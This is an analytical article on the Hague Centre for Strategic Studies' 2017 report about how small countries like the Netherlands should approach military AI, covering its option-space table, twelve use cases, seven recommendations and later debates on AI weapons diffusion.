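# Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense: the 2017 report of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies

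## The report and the military AI debate of 2017

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* is a report by Stephan De Spiegeleire, Matthijs Maas and Tim Sweijs on what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for the defense of smaller countries. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, published it in May 2017. The authors wrote for what they called small- and medium-sized force providers, meaning countries like the Netherlands whose armed forces usually act alongside larger allies. They advised these countries to leave most development of AI weapons to the allies, focus on preventing conflict and making societies more resilient, and start thinking about machines more intelligent than people.

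Military interest in AI was rising fast at the time. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study for the American research organization CNA, reports that most AI experts had thought such a win 15 to 20 years away. The US Department of Defense had already put AI at the center of its long-term plans, and campaigners against "killer robots" wanted to stop part of that work. Most official thinking started from the practical question of how AI could help existing forces fight better, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* treats as too narrow.

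### Authors, money and intended readers

The report came out of the HCSS War Studies Program, which the Dutch Ministry of Defense supported financially. The imprint contains an acknowledgment of this support and a statement that the views are the authors' own. The ministry was also the most obvious reader, since the authors gave Dutch names to the parts of the defense world they described and closed by praising the ministry for having started in the right direction.

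One of the report's main ideas, the "defense and security ecosystem", was already popular at the Dutch defense ministry, which sponsored the report. The term means all the people, companies and groups outside government who could help a country detect or answer security threats. The Dutch defense minister and chief of defense had devoted their Future Force Conference of 2017, with some 1,200 participants, to this concept, and De Spiegeleire and colleagues cite the conference's theme text as joint work of the ministry, HCSS and the conference. The report also included points less welcome to the ministry, such as a warning that expensive traditional weapons programs have powerful supporters inside defense organizations while new ideas often have none.

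The three authors acknowledged that they were neither technical AI specialists nor "military professionals, defense planners, or acquisition practitioners". They relied on other people's overviews of the technology. They considered their distance from the military partly an advantage, because it left them freer to think beyond the weapons a country already owns and the prevailing idea of what an armed force is. That is a fair claim for a report meant to widen a discussion. Their distance helps less in judging whether a particular application would work, and there the report relies mostly on press reports and company announcements.

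### What the authors meant by intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". De Spiegeleire and colleagues started with this definition and then adopted one from John McCarthy's research group at Stanford University, which defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

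"Computational" limits the definition to internal processing, excluding muscle, steel and money. "Achieve goals" means that intelligence is judged by results, and "in the world" means in complex and changing surroundings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* favors this definition because it fits people, animals and machines equally well.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* defined artificial intelligence using a scheme from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The scheme sorts definitions by whether they concern thought or behavior, and by whether the benchmark is human performance or an ideal of rationality. This gives four types: machines that think like humans, think rationally, act like humans or act rationally. The report chose acting rationally, on the grounds that politicians and soldiers care mostly about what a system does, and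 that a machine gives its owner an edge by surpassing people, even if only in reaction time or in sifting information.

The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, instead defined AI as the capability of computers "to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". A planner who starts from human tasks will tend to ask which existing jobs a machine could take over. Starting from goals makes it easier to ask whether a job needs doing at all, as the HCSS report does throughout. But McCarthy's goal-based definition is vague. An army that wins a battle has relied on intelligence, fuel and luck, and the definition gives no way to work out how much each contributed.

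The authors then split AI into three tiers:

- Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. Their examples ran from AlphaGo and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to spam filters and the guidance systems of anti-missile guns.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meets the full range of human performance across any task.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds human intelligence across any task.

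*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* treats only the first of its three tiers, narrow AI, as existing in 2017, though most of the experts it cites expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the middle of the century. It also calls the tiers "generations", which implies that one tier grows into the next. Its argument for this is largely commercial. Google had separate learning programs for search, mail, maps and driverless cars, and it had good reason to connect them because connected programs would serve customers better. The report predicts that the connected whole would move toward general intelligence over time. This explains why a company might want such a system, but not how a set of connected narrow programs would acquire abilities that none of them had before. The three-part scheme also has no natural place for a program that handles many tasks well and others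 badly.

### The view they opposed: AI for the forces that exist

The leading example of the conventional view was the Third Offset Strategy, which US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in November 2014. An offset strategy aims to make up for an opponent's strengths, such as larger numbers, with better technology and better ways of using it. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, became the strategy's chief public advocate and explained the reasoning at length to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015).

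He argued first that the United States was losing the military superiority it had held for 25 years after the Cold War. Russia and China were acquiring guided missiles nearly as good as American ones, so the United States could no longer assume that it could carry an army across an ocean and win. It had long relied on "deterrence by denial", convincing an opponent that an attack would fail, rather than trying to match opponents tank for tank. In the 1950s it relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to deter larger Soviet armies. The nuclear threat lost credibility once the Soviet Union had caught up in strategic nuclear weapons, and from the 1970s the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons precise enough to have a similar effect.

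Now other countries had precise weapons too. Work pointed to eastern Ukraine, where commanders reported being hit by concentrated artillery fire within minutes of switching on a radio. Fighting was speeding up, and Work expected AI and autonomy to drive the third offset as the microprocessor had driven the second. He presented this as a bet, telling his audience, "This is not about certainty, it is about testing and moving forward." In *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), a news story reprinted by DSIAC, a Pentagon information center, he says that the strategy "basically hypothesizes" a new era of humans and machines fighting together. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation* makes the related point that planners knew the intended end state of the first two offsets but not of the third.

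Work named five areas of effort, which De Spiegeleire and colleagues call the five pillars:

1. Learning machines that spot patterns in confusing data and respond faster than people can, for instance in air defense or against cyberattacks.
2. Human-machine collaboration in decisions. The model was "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer playing as a team beat either one alone.
3. Assisted human operations: wearable electronics, head-up displays and exoskeletons for soldiers.
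4. Combat teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, such as the Army's Apache helicopter working with the Gray Eagle drone, or one commander directing a swarm of small drones.
5. Semi-autonomous weapons that share a network and can survive a cyberattack on it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* takes its account of the speech from a *Financial Times* blog and wrongly credits Work with the line that early adoption will be a key advantage. He was quoting advice to businesses from a Bank of America Merrill Lynch report. The error matters little, because Work went on to say that the advice applied directly to military competition. The report is also imprecise about funding. One passage gives a Pentagon request of $12–15 billion for war games and demonstrations of new technology, not all of it AI. Another puts spending under the strategy at up to $18 billion but cites the same Reuters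 story, whose headline gives the $12–15 billion range.

The HCSS report considered this view "incremental", but that word does not quite describe its main disagreement, which was over what military AI was for. The report complained that most thinking about military AI assumed future forces "that look very much like today's". Work would have disputed that. He told the 2015 audience that technology is never the final answer and must come with new kinds of units and new doctrine, and he repeated the point at an Air Force Association conference in September 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*. Although he was open to reorganizing the forces, he still measured their success against another country's armed forces. *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), a Military.com report on the same conference, says he hoped to "restore the margin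 of operational superiority and strengthen conventional deterrence".

### The Defense Science Board's reasons

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* draws on a study by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, for the doctrine behind the American effort. In November 2014, the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked the board which scientific, engineering and policy problems hindered greater use of autonomy "across all warfighting domains". The board finished gathering information in August 2015, and the Pentagon released the study in June 2016.

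The board defined autonomy as delegated decision-making within set limits. An autonomous machine can put together and choose between courses of action to reach its goal, whereas an automated one only follows fixed rules. The board included software that plans or advises ("autonomy at rest") as well as robots and vehicles ("autonomy in motion"). It saw the greatest value where decisions must be fast, data are plentiful and varied, communications keep failing, actions are hard to coordinate, the mission is dangerous, or the task goes on longer than people can endure. It concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" and that the department must move faster, because adversaries could buy much of the same technology. It saw trust as the main obstacle, because commanders would not use systems whose reliability they could not judge.

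The board then narrowed its attention to four areas: protection, battlefield awareness, the application of force, and logistics. It did so because the department's mission was too broad for an exhaustive search for uses, and because these areas "could immediately adopt existing autonomous technologies". Budgets were tight, so the board decided against major new programs and proposed ten demonstrations to show commanders quick results. These included underwater vehicles that clear mines, software that extracts urgent intelligence from captured documents and media, and systems that predict supply needs. The board saw no need to solve the long-term problem of general intelligence in order to build valuable applications with narrow aims.

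De Spiegeleire and colleagues had "no quarrel with most of the recommendations". But they objected that the board had applied its list of conditions almost entirely to fighting an enemy, when the list could also apply to preventing a conflict or strengthening a society. They called the result an agenda to "insert" AI into the dominant way of thinking about armed force, and quoted the passage about the breadth of the mission as proof.

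The criticism is partly right, since the ten demonstrations do serve military operations. But the board was answering a question about warfighting, and complaints about that question should be directed at the officials who asked it. The board also looked further than its critics acknowledged. Its longer-term "stretch problems" included an early warning system for understanding global social movements, which comes close to the kind of prevention the HCSS report favored. FAS's *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* makes what may be a more serious criticism, that the board did not look in any depth at how autonomous technology might fail catastrophically.

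### Four countries

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* used open sources to survey four especially active countries and found that most of the effort was going into operations and weapons. In China it described close ties between companies and the armed forces, a plan to move from "informatized" to "intelligentized" warfare, and work on cruise missiles with more AI in their guidance. It suggested that Chinese commanders might give up human control for speed more readily than American ones. Israel used self-driving vehicles to patrol the Gaza border and had the Harpy drone, which reportedly could find and attack radars without human supervision, though the report warned that outsiders could hardly check what Israeli companies said about their AI. Russia lagged in machine learning but was building armed ground robots and had used the Uran-6, a mine-clearing robot, in Syria.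 People still controlled most of these machines remotely, and the Russian defense establishment was uneasy about full autonomy. The United States led the field. Its yearly spending on drones had grown from $283 million in 2000 to $2.9 billion in 2016, and its fleet from 167 aircraft in 2002 to about 11,000 in 2013. Much of the evidence came from newspapers, trade magazines and manufacturers, so the survey is a better record of what governments and companies wanted the world to believe in early 2017 than of what their systems could do.

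### The campaign against autonomous weapons

A third group rejected the other two groups' assumption that armed forces should adopt AI wherever it gave an advantage. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, wanted an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It objected on moral and legal grounds as much as technical ones, arguing that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes.

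American officials mostly answered with reassurance. Work told the 2016 conference that the Pentagon was not trying to build "Skynet", the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, and that it wanted to speed up human control of forces. The Defense Science Board treated objections as something to manage, advising officials to "anticipate cultural objections to the use of autonomy" and to give every autonomous program a communications plan.

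De Spiegeleire and colleagues called public unease about AI in the "kill-chain" understandable and wanted an open debate on law, ethics and privacy before any large-scale use. They doubted that a ban would hold, since societies have a poor or at best mixed record of giving up strategically powerful technologies. They proposed shifting the discussion to prevention and resilience, where they expected more agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, its summary of the study, HCSS likewise promises a debate "more fruitful" than the heated one about killer drones.

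Using AI to calm conflicts abroad does not settle whether a country's own missiles may choose their targets. If the country buys its weapons from a larger ally, someone else will already have made part of that decision. Prevention also has its own difficulties, because software that looks for future troublemakers has to watch many people who will never cause trouble. The authors recognized some of these problems and admitted that earlier disputes over surveillance and drones might already have "poisoned the proverbial well".

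### Other studies of 2017 and 2018

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* described the public literature on military AI at the time of writing as small and "remarkably conventional". That literature grew quickly over the next year, and most of the best-known studies dealt with the United States.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, had published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* in January 2017 for Chatham House, the London think tank. She was cautious about how far military machines could act on their own, because computers coped badly with uncertainty. She also worried that commercial firms were drawing talent and money away from the defense industry. Her advice was not aimed at any one country, though much of her evidence was American.

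In July 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* at Harvard's Belfer Center, a study for the US intelligence community's research agency. They asked how the United States could keep its lead and limit the dangers, and they looked for lessons in the history of nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber tools and biotechnology. Like the HCSS report, their study covered information and the economy as well as the battlefield.

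Ilachinski, writing for CNA in October 2017, asked what AI meant for American autonomous weapons and identified four gaps: commercial technology moved faster than the Pentagon could buy it, officials underestimated how unpredictable autonomous systems are, there was no agreed framework for autonomy, and the people designing the systems worked apart from those planning how to use them. AlphaGo's programmers could not state the rules it used to choose its moves, and he expected the same of future weapons that learn by similar methods. This unpredictability is a stronger reason for caution about AI weapons than anything in the HCSS report's argument about cost.

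The US Congressional Research Service followed in April 2018 with *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Daniel Hoadley and Nathan Lucas. They wrote it for members of Congress, who needed to know what the technology might do, what rivals were doing, and which funding and oversight questions they would face.

The HCSS report differs from these studies mainly in its client. A country the size of the Netherlands cannot lead the development of military AI, so the report considers where such a country would get the most security for its money. It presents a table of options ranging from existing weapons to superintelligence. The American studies gave advice on how to stay ahead, very little of which the Dutch government could have used.

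### Reception and later work

The report has little traceable influence. The website of the security policy journal *Connections* lists one article that cites De Spiegeleire and colleagues, a 2020 paper by Oleksandr Polischuk on an "ecosystem platform" for Ukraine's defense and security sector. The list is not a full citation count, and other scholars may well have used the report. Influence on Dutch policy is even harder to establish. The ministry had taken up both AI and ecosystems before May 2017, so its later interest in either is not evidence of the report's influence.

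De Spiegeleire and Sweijs gave an interview about the study to NOS op 3, a news service of the Dutch public broadcaster. It focused on AI and worries about killer robots, the discussion they had hoped to move away from. According to HCSS, Sweijs was on the program of a January 2018 conference on AI and warfare at the Royal Higher Institute for Defence in Brussels. HCSS has since become home to the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. Maas went on to specialize in AI governance, earning a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and then holding research posts.

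## The report's argument: four layers of defense and three generations of AI

De Spiegeleire and colleagues argued for looking beyond weapons by drawing comparisons with human evolution and modern business. They then set out a small country's choices in a table called the "option space" and illustrated them with twelve possible uses of AI.

### The lesson from evolution

The report's argument starts with how poorly equipped people are for a fight. They are smaller than elephants, weaker than most other primates and slower than a small dog, and they have no claws, venom or armor. Yet they have beaten every competitor since what the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls the Cognitive Revolution, about 70,000 years ago. By Harari's count, some 200 genera of land mammals weighing over 100 pounds existed then. People had wiped out about half of them by the time farming began, before they had the wheel,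 writing or iron tools.

De Spiegeleire and colleagues credit human success to intelligence, which let people make weapons and also learn to cooperate with strangers and pass on what they knew. They consider cooperation decisive, and their best evidence is the Neanderthals, who were stronger than *Homo sapiens* and had bigger brains but still died out. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, but the example favors social habits over brainpower. They overlook this in their conclusion, where they describe AI as "a quantum leap in raw intelligence". If cooperation was decisive, the important question is whether AI will help people organize themselves better, and evidence from evolution can't answer it.

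The comparison is weaker when both sides are human, because rival states, unlike mammoths, can form alliances and copy each other's weapons. The report acknowledges that human groups have always fought each other with weapons as well as wits. Since at least 8000 BC, people have built ever more destructive arms, up to nuclear weapons, while also improving their propaganda, espionage, communications and logistics.

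This 70,000-year history does not show what a defense ministry should buy with its next million euros. A country short of ammunition may get more from ammunition than from software. Guided missiles are also products of human intelligence, so the history does not show where to apply that intelligence either. The Cold War is a better precedent, because both sides were human and heavily armed. The report argues in a footnote that the West prevailed less through military force than through an economy and society that adapted better to new technology. But Western countries paid for large armies and nuclear arsenals throughout, so the case supports having both military strength and an adaptable economy and society.

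### Armies as an invention

The report then separates physical technologies, such as the steam engine, from "social technologies", which are ways of organizing people, such as the division of labor, the modern company, the civil service and the nation state. It argues that social technologies changed the world more than machines did, and that people wrongly take them for permanent.

The report regards today's armed force as one more such invention, made up of uniformed soldiers in a hierarchy, equipment made of steel, engines and explosives, and a ministry behind them. Tribes, clans and religious groups all used armed force before the nation state became the main international actor, a change political scientists often date to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The report also pokes fun at science fiction in which aliens cross the universe in steel ships and then shoot missiles at each other.

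This is a useful reminder that armies have changed before and can change again, but it leaves open when they will change and into what. The report acknowledges that it uses "industrial age" loosely, since metal weapons go back to the Bronze Age and firearms at least to the Renaissance. Armies of ranked, disciplined soldiers are also much older than the steam engine, and since they have survived several changes of technology, they may survive another.

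### Defense as a platform

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* takes its model of what might come next from *Platform Revolution* (2016), a book by Geoffrey Parker, Marshall Van Alstyne and Sangeet Paul Choudary. A traditional company works like a pipeline, buying materials, making something and selling it. A platform company connects outsiders who have something to offer with outsiders who want it, as Airbnb does with homeowners and travelers. Van Alstyne calls this "an inverted firm", because partners and users create the value. According to MIT Sloan, he gave the example of Twitter, which was worth $25 billion with 3,300 employees, while the *New York Times* was worth $6 billion with 3,700.

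De Spiegeleire and colleagues asked whether defense organizations could produce security in the same way. Outsiders would provide much of the information and take some of the action. These could include app developers, AI researchers, companies that need stable markets, and farmers and fishermen with smartphones in unstable regions. The defense organization would use data and AI to encourage and connect them without trying to command them.

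*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* argues in a footnote that defense can be disrupted much as room rental was, because it is becoming a matter of information and armed forces are less and less able to control who takes part. According to *Platform Revolution*, an industry is ready for disruption if it deals heavily in information, depends on gatekeepers who cannot handle much more volume, has many scattered suppliers, and leaves some participants knowing far more than others. A skeptic would object that defense is physical, that the state guards its monopoly on legitimate violence, that a few large companies sell to a few governments, and that secrecy exists for good reasons. The report replies that this is an industrial-age view of defense, and that people in the car business also thought Detroit was safe until Silicon Valley upended it.

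Detroit was a poor example, because although ride-hailing apps had changed how people got a lift by 2017, their drivers still needed cars, and conventional manufacturers built nearly all of them. Parker and Van Alstyne are also more cautious than their Dutch readers. Brown, in *How to tell if your industry is ready for platform transformation*, reports their view that platforms struggle where the value lies in expensive physical assets, where a product has many interdependent parts, where regulation is heavy, or where failure costs lives. A fighter jet meets all four conditions, and Van Alstyne used aircraft as an example himself: "If it's a Boeing aircraft, you would never crowdsource that."

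Other parts of defense are better candidates for platforms. Parker told Brown that warehousing and shipping have unused capacity and are ripe for platforms, and armed forces do a great deal of both. He also expects physical supply chains to become easier to disrupt as information adds more to their value. Gathering news from a conflict zone is a good candidate too, because it is entirely information work. But unlike Airbnb, a network that accepts reports from anyone in a conflict zone will accept them from the enemy, and people who contribute, such as a fisherman who informs on a militia, may be in danger.

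*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* draws on evolution, institutional history and business to conclude that it would be a mistake to class AI with stealth or precision-guided weapons, which let similar forces do similar things better. AI might change who does the work of defense and what that work is, so its largest effects may lie outside weapons. This is plausible for intelligence gathering, administration and logistics, but much less so for combat. Knowing where the effects will be largest also wouldn't settle where money buys the most security.

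Maas later studied arguments that rely on metaphor. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarizes an article in which he warns that figures of speech could determine the shape of AI policy and urges policymakers to choose them carefully. His advice also applies to the phrase "defense as a platform."

### The four layers

The report pictures defense as four concentric circles, each with a Dutch example:

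- The Netherlands Defense Force is the armed force itself, the people who carry out military operations.
- The Netherlands Defense Organization is the ministry and the support services that keep the force working.
- The Netherlands Defense and Security Organizations are all the parts of government with some responsibility for security. Dutch departments already worked together on missions abroad, cybersecurity, counterterrorism and water security, though the authors called the trend "glacially slow".
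- The Netherlands Defense and Security Ecosystem adds the potential helpers outside government. It is mostly invisible in quiet times and appears when a threat makes citizens rally around the flag or foreigners voice their support.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* adapts business shorthand such as B2B (business-to-business) to describe dealings between layers. A2A means one armed force dealing with another, which the report considers the traditional idea of defense. E2I means the ecosystem dealing with an individual. The "I" comes from Ginni Rometty, then head of IBM, who had argued that companies should get to know people as more than customers. The report suggests that defense might likewise bypass institutions and deal with each person directly. This would require a defense ministry to have detailed knowledge of private citizens, a much larger step than a company getting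 to know people mostly to improve its advertising.

AI would do different work in each layer. In the armed force, it would find targets and plan operations. In the ministry, it would take over parts of recruitment, purchasing and budgeting. Across the government, it would read documents from departments that do not read each other's. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* asks whether European officials who protect farmers from imports know how this affects the prospects of young North Africans, and so Europe's security. Software could point out such a conflict between policies, but it could not make an agriculture minister care about it, and the report leaves open whether "wily politicians" would act on what they learned.

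### The option space

The table sets the four layers against the three generations of AI. In slightly plainer words than the original, it gives this advice to a small or medium-sized country:

| Layer | Narrow AI (ANI) | General AI (AGI) | Superintelligence (ASI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Watch the leading countries and buy when a good chance comes up | Check how robust the current force structure is | No separate entry |
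| Ministry of Defense | Find short-term challenges and opportunities | Find long-term challenges and opportunities | No separate entry |
| Whole government | Find short-term challenges and opportunities | Find long-term challenges and opportunities | Start a dialogue with everyone who has a stake |
| Defense and security ecosystem | Look for new niches | Look for new niches | Rethink defense from the ground up, because the challenges and opportunities are existential |

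The conventional view that the report opposes fits into the top-left cell, and the table shows well how much that view leaves out. But the table offers little practical guidance. Four of its ten entries amount to "find challenges and opportunities" and two to "look for new niches". Only the top-left cell contains something like a purchasing rule, and the report urges small countries to stop concentrating on that cell.

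The axes also differ in that the three generations of AI are supposed to arrive one after another, whereas all four layers of defense already exist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* calls the layers "possibly generations" too. This fits the report's view that the ecosystem is the future of defense, but the diagram then assumes that conclusion.

### Down and to the right

An orange arrow across the table points toward the bottom-right corner, and the text explains it as two separate moves.

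Moving down the layers means shifting attention from the armed force toward the ecosystem. The report's reasons for doing so are mostly about markets. Secrecy and a small number of suppliers make weapons expensive and their purchase political. Ministries can use much the same software as any large office, although the report concedes that this has gone wrong before, citing the "SAP debacle" with business software in many defense organizations. In the ecosystem, a small country can start with free, open-source AI, whereas it cannot build a new generation of fighter jet.

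Moving right means preparing for more general AI. The report expected the line between civilian and military technology to blur as AI became more general. Civilian developers would have to solve security and privacy problems that armed forces also face, and armed forces could build on civilian products. Since even large defense ministries could no longer match the resources of Google or Amazon, a nimble small country might use these companies' products as well as a big one could.

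A ministry could make the first of these moves immediately. It could not buy general AI in 2017, so moving right could only mean planning, and the report seems to recommend this less firmly. The executive summary recommends the lower and right-hand regions together. The conclusion mentions the right-hand side only in a parenthesis and makes it depend on how the trend toward superintelligence develops, and the formal recommendation on what to build mentions only the lower regions. The conclusion claims "far superior value for money" outside the top-left cell but gives no costs or benefits for the other cells.

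### Uses of AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* presents twelve use cases to start a discussion and marks each with shorthand for the layers it involves. Eight of the twelve include A2A, the layer the report encourages readers to look beyond. The report explains that the list reflects the existing literature, but the outer circle, where it predicts the best value, has the fewest examples.

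Target recognition belongs to the armed force layer. A pilot must fly close to a target to identify it by eye, which puts the aircraft within reach of air defenses. Radar works from a safer distance but produces too many false alarms, which can lead to civilian deaths. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had started a program called TRACE to develop recognition software for existing radars, and the start-up Deep Learning Analytics had built a prototype. The software was required to keep false alarms low in cluttered surroundings, resist decoys and learn from few examples. The report says such systems can combine "the best of both worlds", but it gives no error rates to support this claim.

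The same use case covers the choice of targets across a whole campaign. American forces used a six-step cycle, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results, with delays at every step. Software could shorten the cycle by combining information from many sources. In one example, it identifies a building as a hospital by checking an aid organization's database, which is safer than relying on the commander to know. The database must be up to date, however, because a faster cycle leaves less time to notice that a hospital has moved.

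Handing a mission from one unit to the next involves both the armed force and the organization behind it. The outgoing soldiers are tired and want to go home. They have little time with their replacements, cannot be sure which information will matter later, and have stored much of what they know in unsorted files on laptops. Traditionally, the two units met and the old one passed on whatever documents it thought important. The report proposed putting everything the departing unit had written, including after-action reports, intelligence and briefings, into a system that the new unit could query throughout its tour. This is among the report's most convincing ideas, because it tackles a well-defined problem and a wrong answer need not be fatal. However, the system would contain only what somebody wrote down, and an officer's sense of which village elder to trust may never have been recorded.

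The report places document sorting and intelligence sharing at the level of the ministry and the wider government. Before a document moves from a more secret network to a less secret one, a person usually has to check that it contains nothing too sensitive, which is slow and error-prone. The report suggests that IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, might do this more accurately. Watson might also catch cases where several individually harmless documents together reveal a secret.

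Sharing intelligence between allies is harder, since each service fears leaks and double agents in the others. The report points to two techniques that could help. "Privacy-preserving deep learning" lets several organizations train one system on their combined data without showing each other the data. Microsoft's CryptoNets used homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data, so that a trained network could take in an encrypted question and return an encrypted answer. According to the report, allies could gain most of the benefits of pooling their intelligence without exposing it. This conflates two problems, because CryptoNets protected the use of a trained system but did not by themselves make it safe to train one on several countries' secrets. A double agent with permission to ask questions could also still read the answers.

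Seven further use cases get shorter treatment:

- Cyber operations: a system from MIT and the start-up PatternEx could review 3.6 billion lines of log files a day and detect 85% of attacks. Software that finds flaws in order to fix them can also help an attacker exploit them.
- Awareness of surroundings: drones could watch larger areas, and translation software could replace scarce interpreters. DARPA's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship designed to follow submarines for months, might undermine nuclear deterrence by making missile submarines easier to find.
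- Planning and staffing: software could match soldiers to missions using their skills, past performance and schedules.
- Analysis of opponents and populations: researchers who studied 2,200 incidents involving the Islamic State (ISIS) found that waves of car bombs in Baghdad often came before attacks on northern Iraqi cities, perhaps as a diversion.
- Lessons learned: soldiers could search the records of earlier operations, and tutoring programs could adapt to each student.
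- Choosing equipment: planners usually compare only three or four options over 12 to 18 months, and AI might make this faster and more rigorous.
- Medicine: software could rank a patient's most serious problems or work out the safest way to evacuate the wounded.

The remaining two, conflict prevention and societal resilience, are the ones in which the authors expected AI to matter most.

### The seven recommendations

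The report ends with seven recommendations for small and medium-sized countries:

1. Think about AI from the security goals the country wants to reach, and not from the forces and partnerships it already has.
2. List the AI applications that existing organizations could adopt quickly, and find someone to push and test them, especially those for prevention and resilience.
3. Talk to people across the whole ecosystem about the opportunities and about the legal, ethical and privacy problems.
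4. Start designing a mix of capabilities, partnerships, concepts and policies that concentrates on the lower part of the table.
5. Keep up with AI by involving the whole ecosystem, because the old "golden triangle" of government, industry and research institutes is too narrow.
6. Give promising new ideas a fair chance against expensive existing programs with powerful supporters.
7. Start thinking about superintelligence and join the people already working on it, which might also open a way to talk with China and Russia.

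None of these recommendations has a budget, a deadline or a named program. The call for quick results is the most practical, and a ministry could have started with something like the mission handover system. But it is in tension with the opening advice, because the quickest applications are those that fit the existing organization.

De Spiegeleire and colleagues close by praising the Dutch Ministry of Defense, partly on the basis of its strategic knowledge and innovation agenda for 2016–2020 (*Strategische Kennis- en Innovatieagenda*). The ministry had prepared that agenda in consultation with the rest of the golden triangle, namely research institutes, including HCSS itself, and a foundation representing the defense industry. HCSS may therefore have been praising some of its own advice.

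## Should small countries buy AI weapons from allies and invest in prevention?

The advice to small countries was based on two claims. The first was that AI weapons would cost so much that only the largest powers could lead in them. The second was that a small country would gain more security by using AI to prevent conflicts and help societies withstand them. Events since 2017 have tested the first claim fairly hard and the second much less.

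### The case for waiting and buying

Weapons prices had risen steeply for decades, and De Spiegeleire and colleagues expected the price of AI weapons to rise in the same way. They thought the bill for a country that concentrated on them would probably be "exorbitant". In support they cited two economic studies of defense inflation and a 1979 joke by the American aerospace executive Norman Augustine, who predicted that by 2054 the whole US defense budget would buy a single tactical aircraft.

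The Pentagon had more money than anyone else and a lead in AI, and the new Trump administration was giving it a further boost. The authors argued that whatever it developed would be expensive, but that a finished American product would probably be better value than anything a small European country could develop alone. They therefore advised such a country to watch the leaders and buy when a good chance came up. They also expected openings in which a small country might sensibly invest some of its own money in weapons research. Their model was the Dutch defense industry, which had profited in recent big purchases from research that larger allies had paid for.

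The 2017 report was right about American spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related defense investments. This is only a request, and "AI-related" can be defined broadly, but no country the size of the Netherlands could come close to that amount for long.

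The report gives no figures for its value-for-money claim, and its evidence on inflation comes from conventional equipment such as combat aircraft. Software is different because a second copy costs almost nothing.

The report's own list of use cases also includes a counterexample. In 2016 a program called ALPHA repeatedly beat Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, in simulated dogfights. It planned its moves in less than a millisecond and needed no more computing power than a $29 Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. Simulated combat is easier than real combat, and ALPHA would still need an aircraft to fight outside a simulator. But the aircraft would be the expensive part, which suggests that an AI system might be cheap if the machine carrying it is cheap.

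### How military AI spreads

Whether a country can safely wait depends on how fast the technology spreads to others. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) addressed this question in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published a year after the HCSS report. His "adoption capacity theory" considers a new military technology's unit cost, whether businesses also want it, and how much an armed force must reorganize to use it well.

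Technologies with commercial uses usually spread quickly. Nineteenth-century railroads could move armies, but companies also wanted them for shipping goods, so dense networks appeared in many countries and no army gained a lasting advantage. Few countries have managed to copy stealth aircraft, which are expensive, very complicated and useful only to militaries.

Horowitz thought military AI could either spread quickly or give the leading powers a longer advantage. The same kind of program can label vacation photos or search drone video for vehicles. Training it may take a lot of computing power, but once trained it runs on far less and is easy to copy. If most useful military AI is like this, countries with advanced economies will be able to follow the leaders closely. However, software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian equivalent, and even image recognition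 adapted from civilian use may need protection against jamming and hacking. If most military AI needs such specialized work, the leading powers would keep their advantage for longer.

Buying from an ally makes the most sense for this second kind of AI, which a small country would struggle to build or copy. The advice is weaker for commercial AI, which will arrive anyway. Waiting for it could still be risky, because the country's enemies will get it too and may start using it sooner.

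Horowitz also identified a motive for building AI weapons other than leading the field. Rich countries with small populations and high wages, such as Australia, Canada and many in Europe, often have trouble recruiting soldiers, so machines that replace people are more valuable to them than to countries with plenty of recruits. The Netherlands fits that description rather well.

### What the buyer gives up

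A country that buys its weapons abroad depends on the seller for spare parts and repairs, and with AI weapons it may also depend on the seller for retraining the software. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that software for recognizing targets needs a constant supply of fresh battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. If an army bought a sealed product, its own engineers can't retrain the software, so it has to ask the manufacturer, which may have other customers to serve first or a government that objects.

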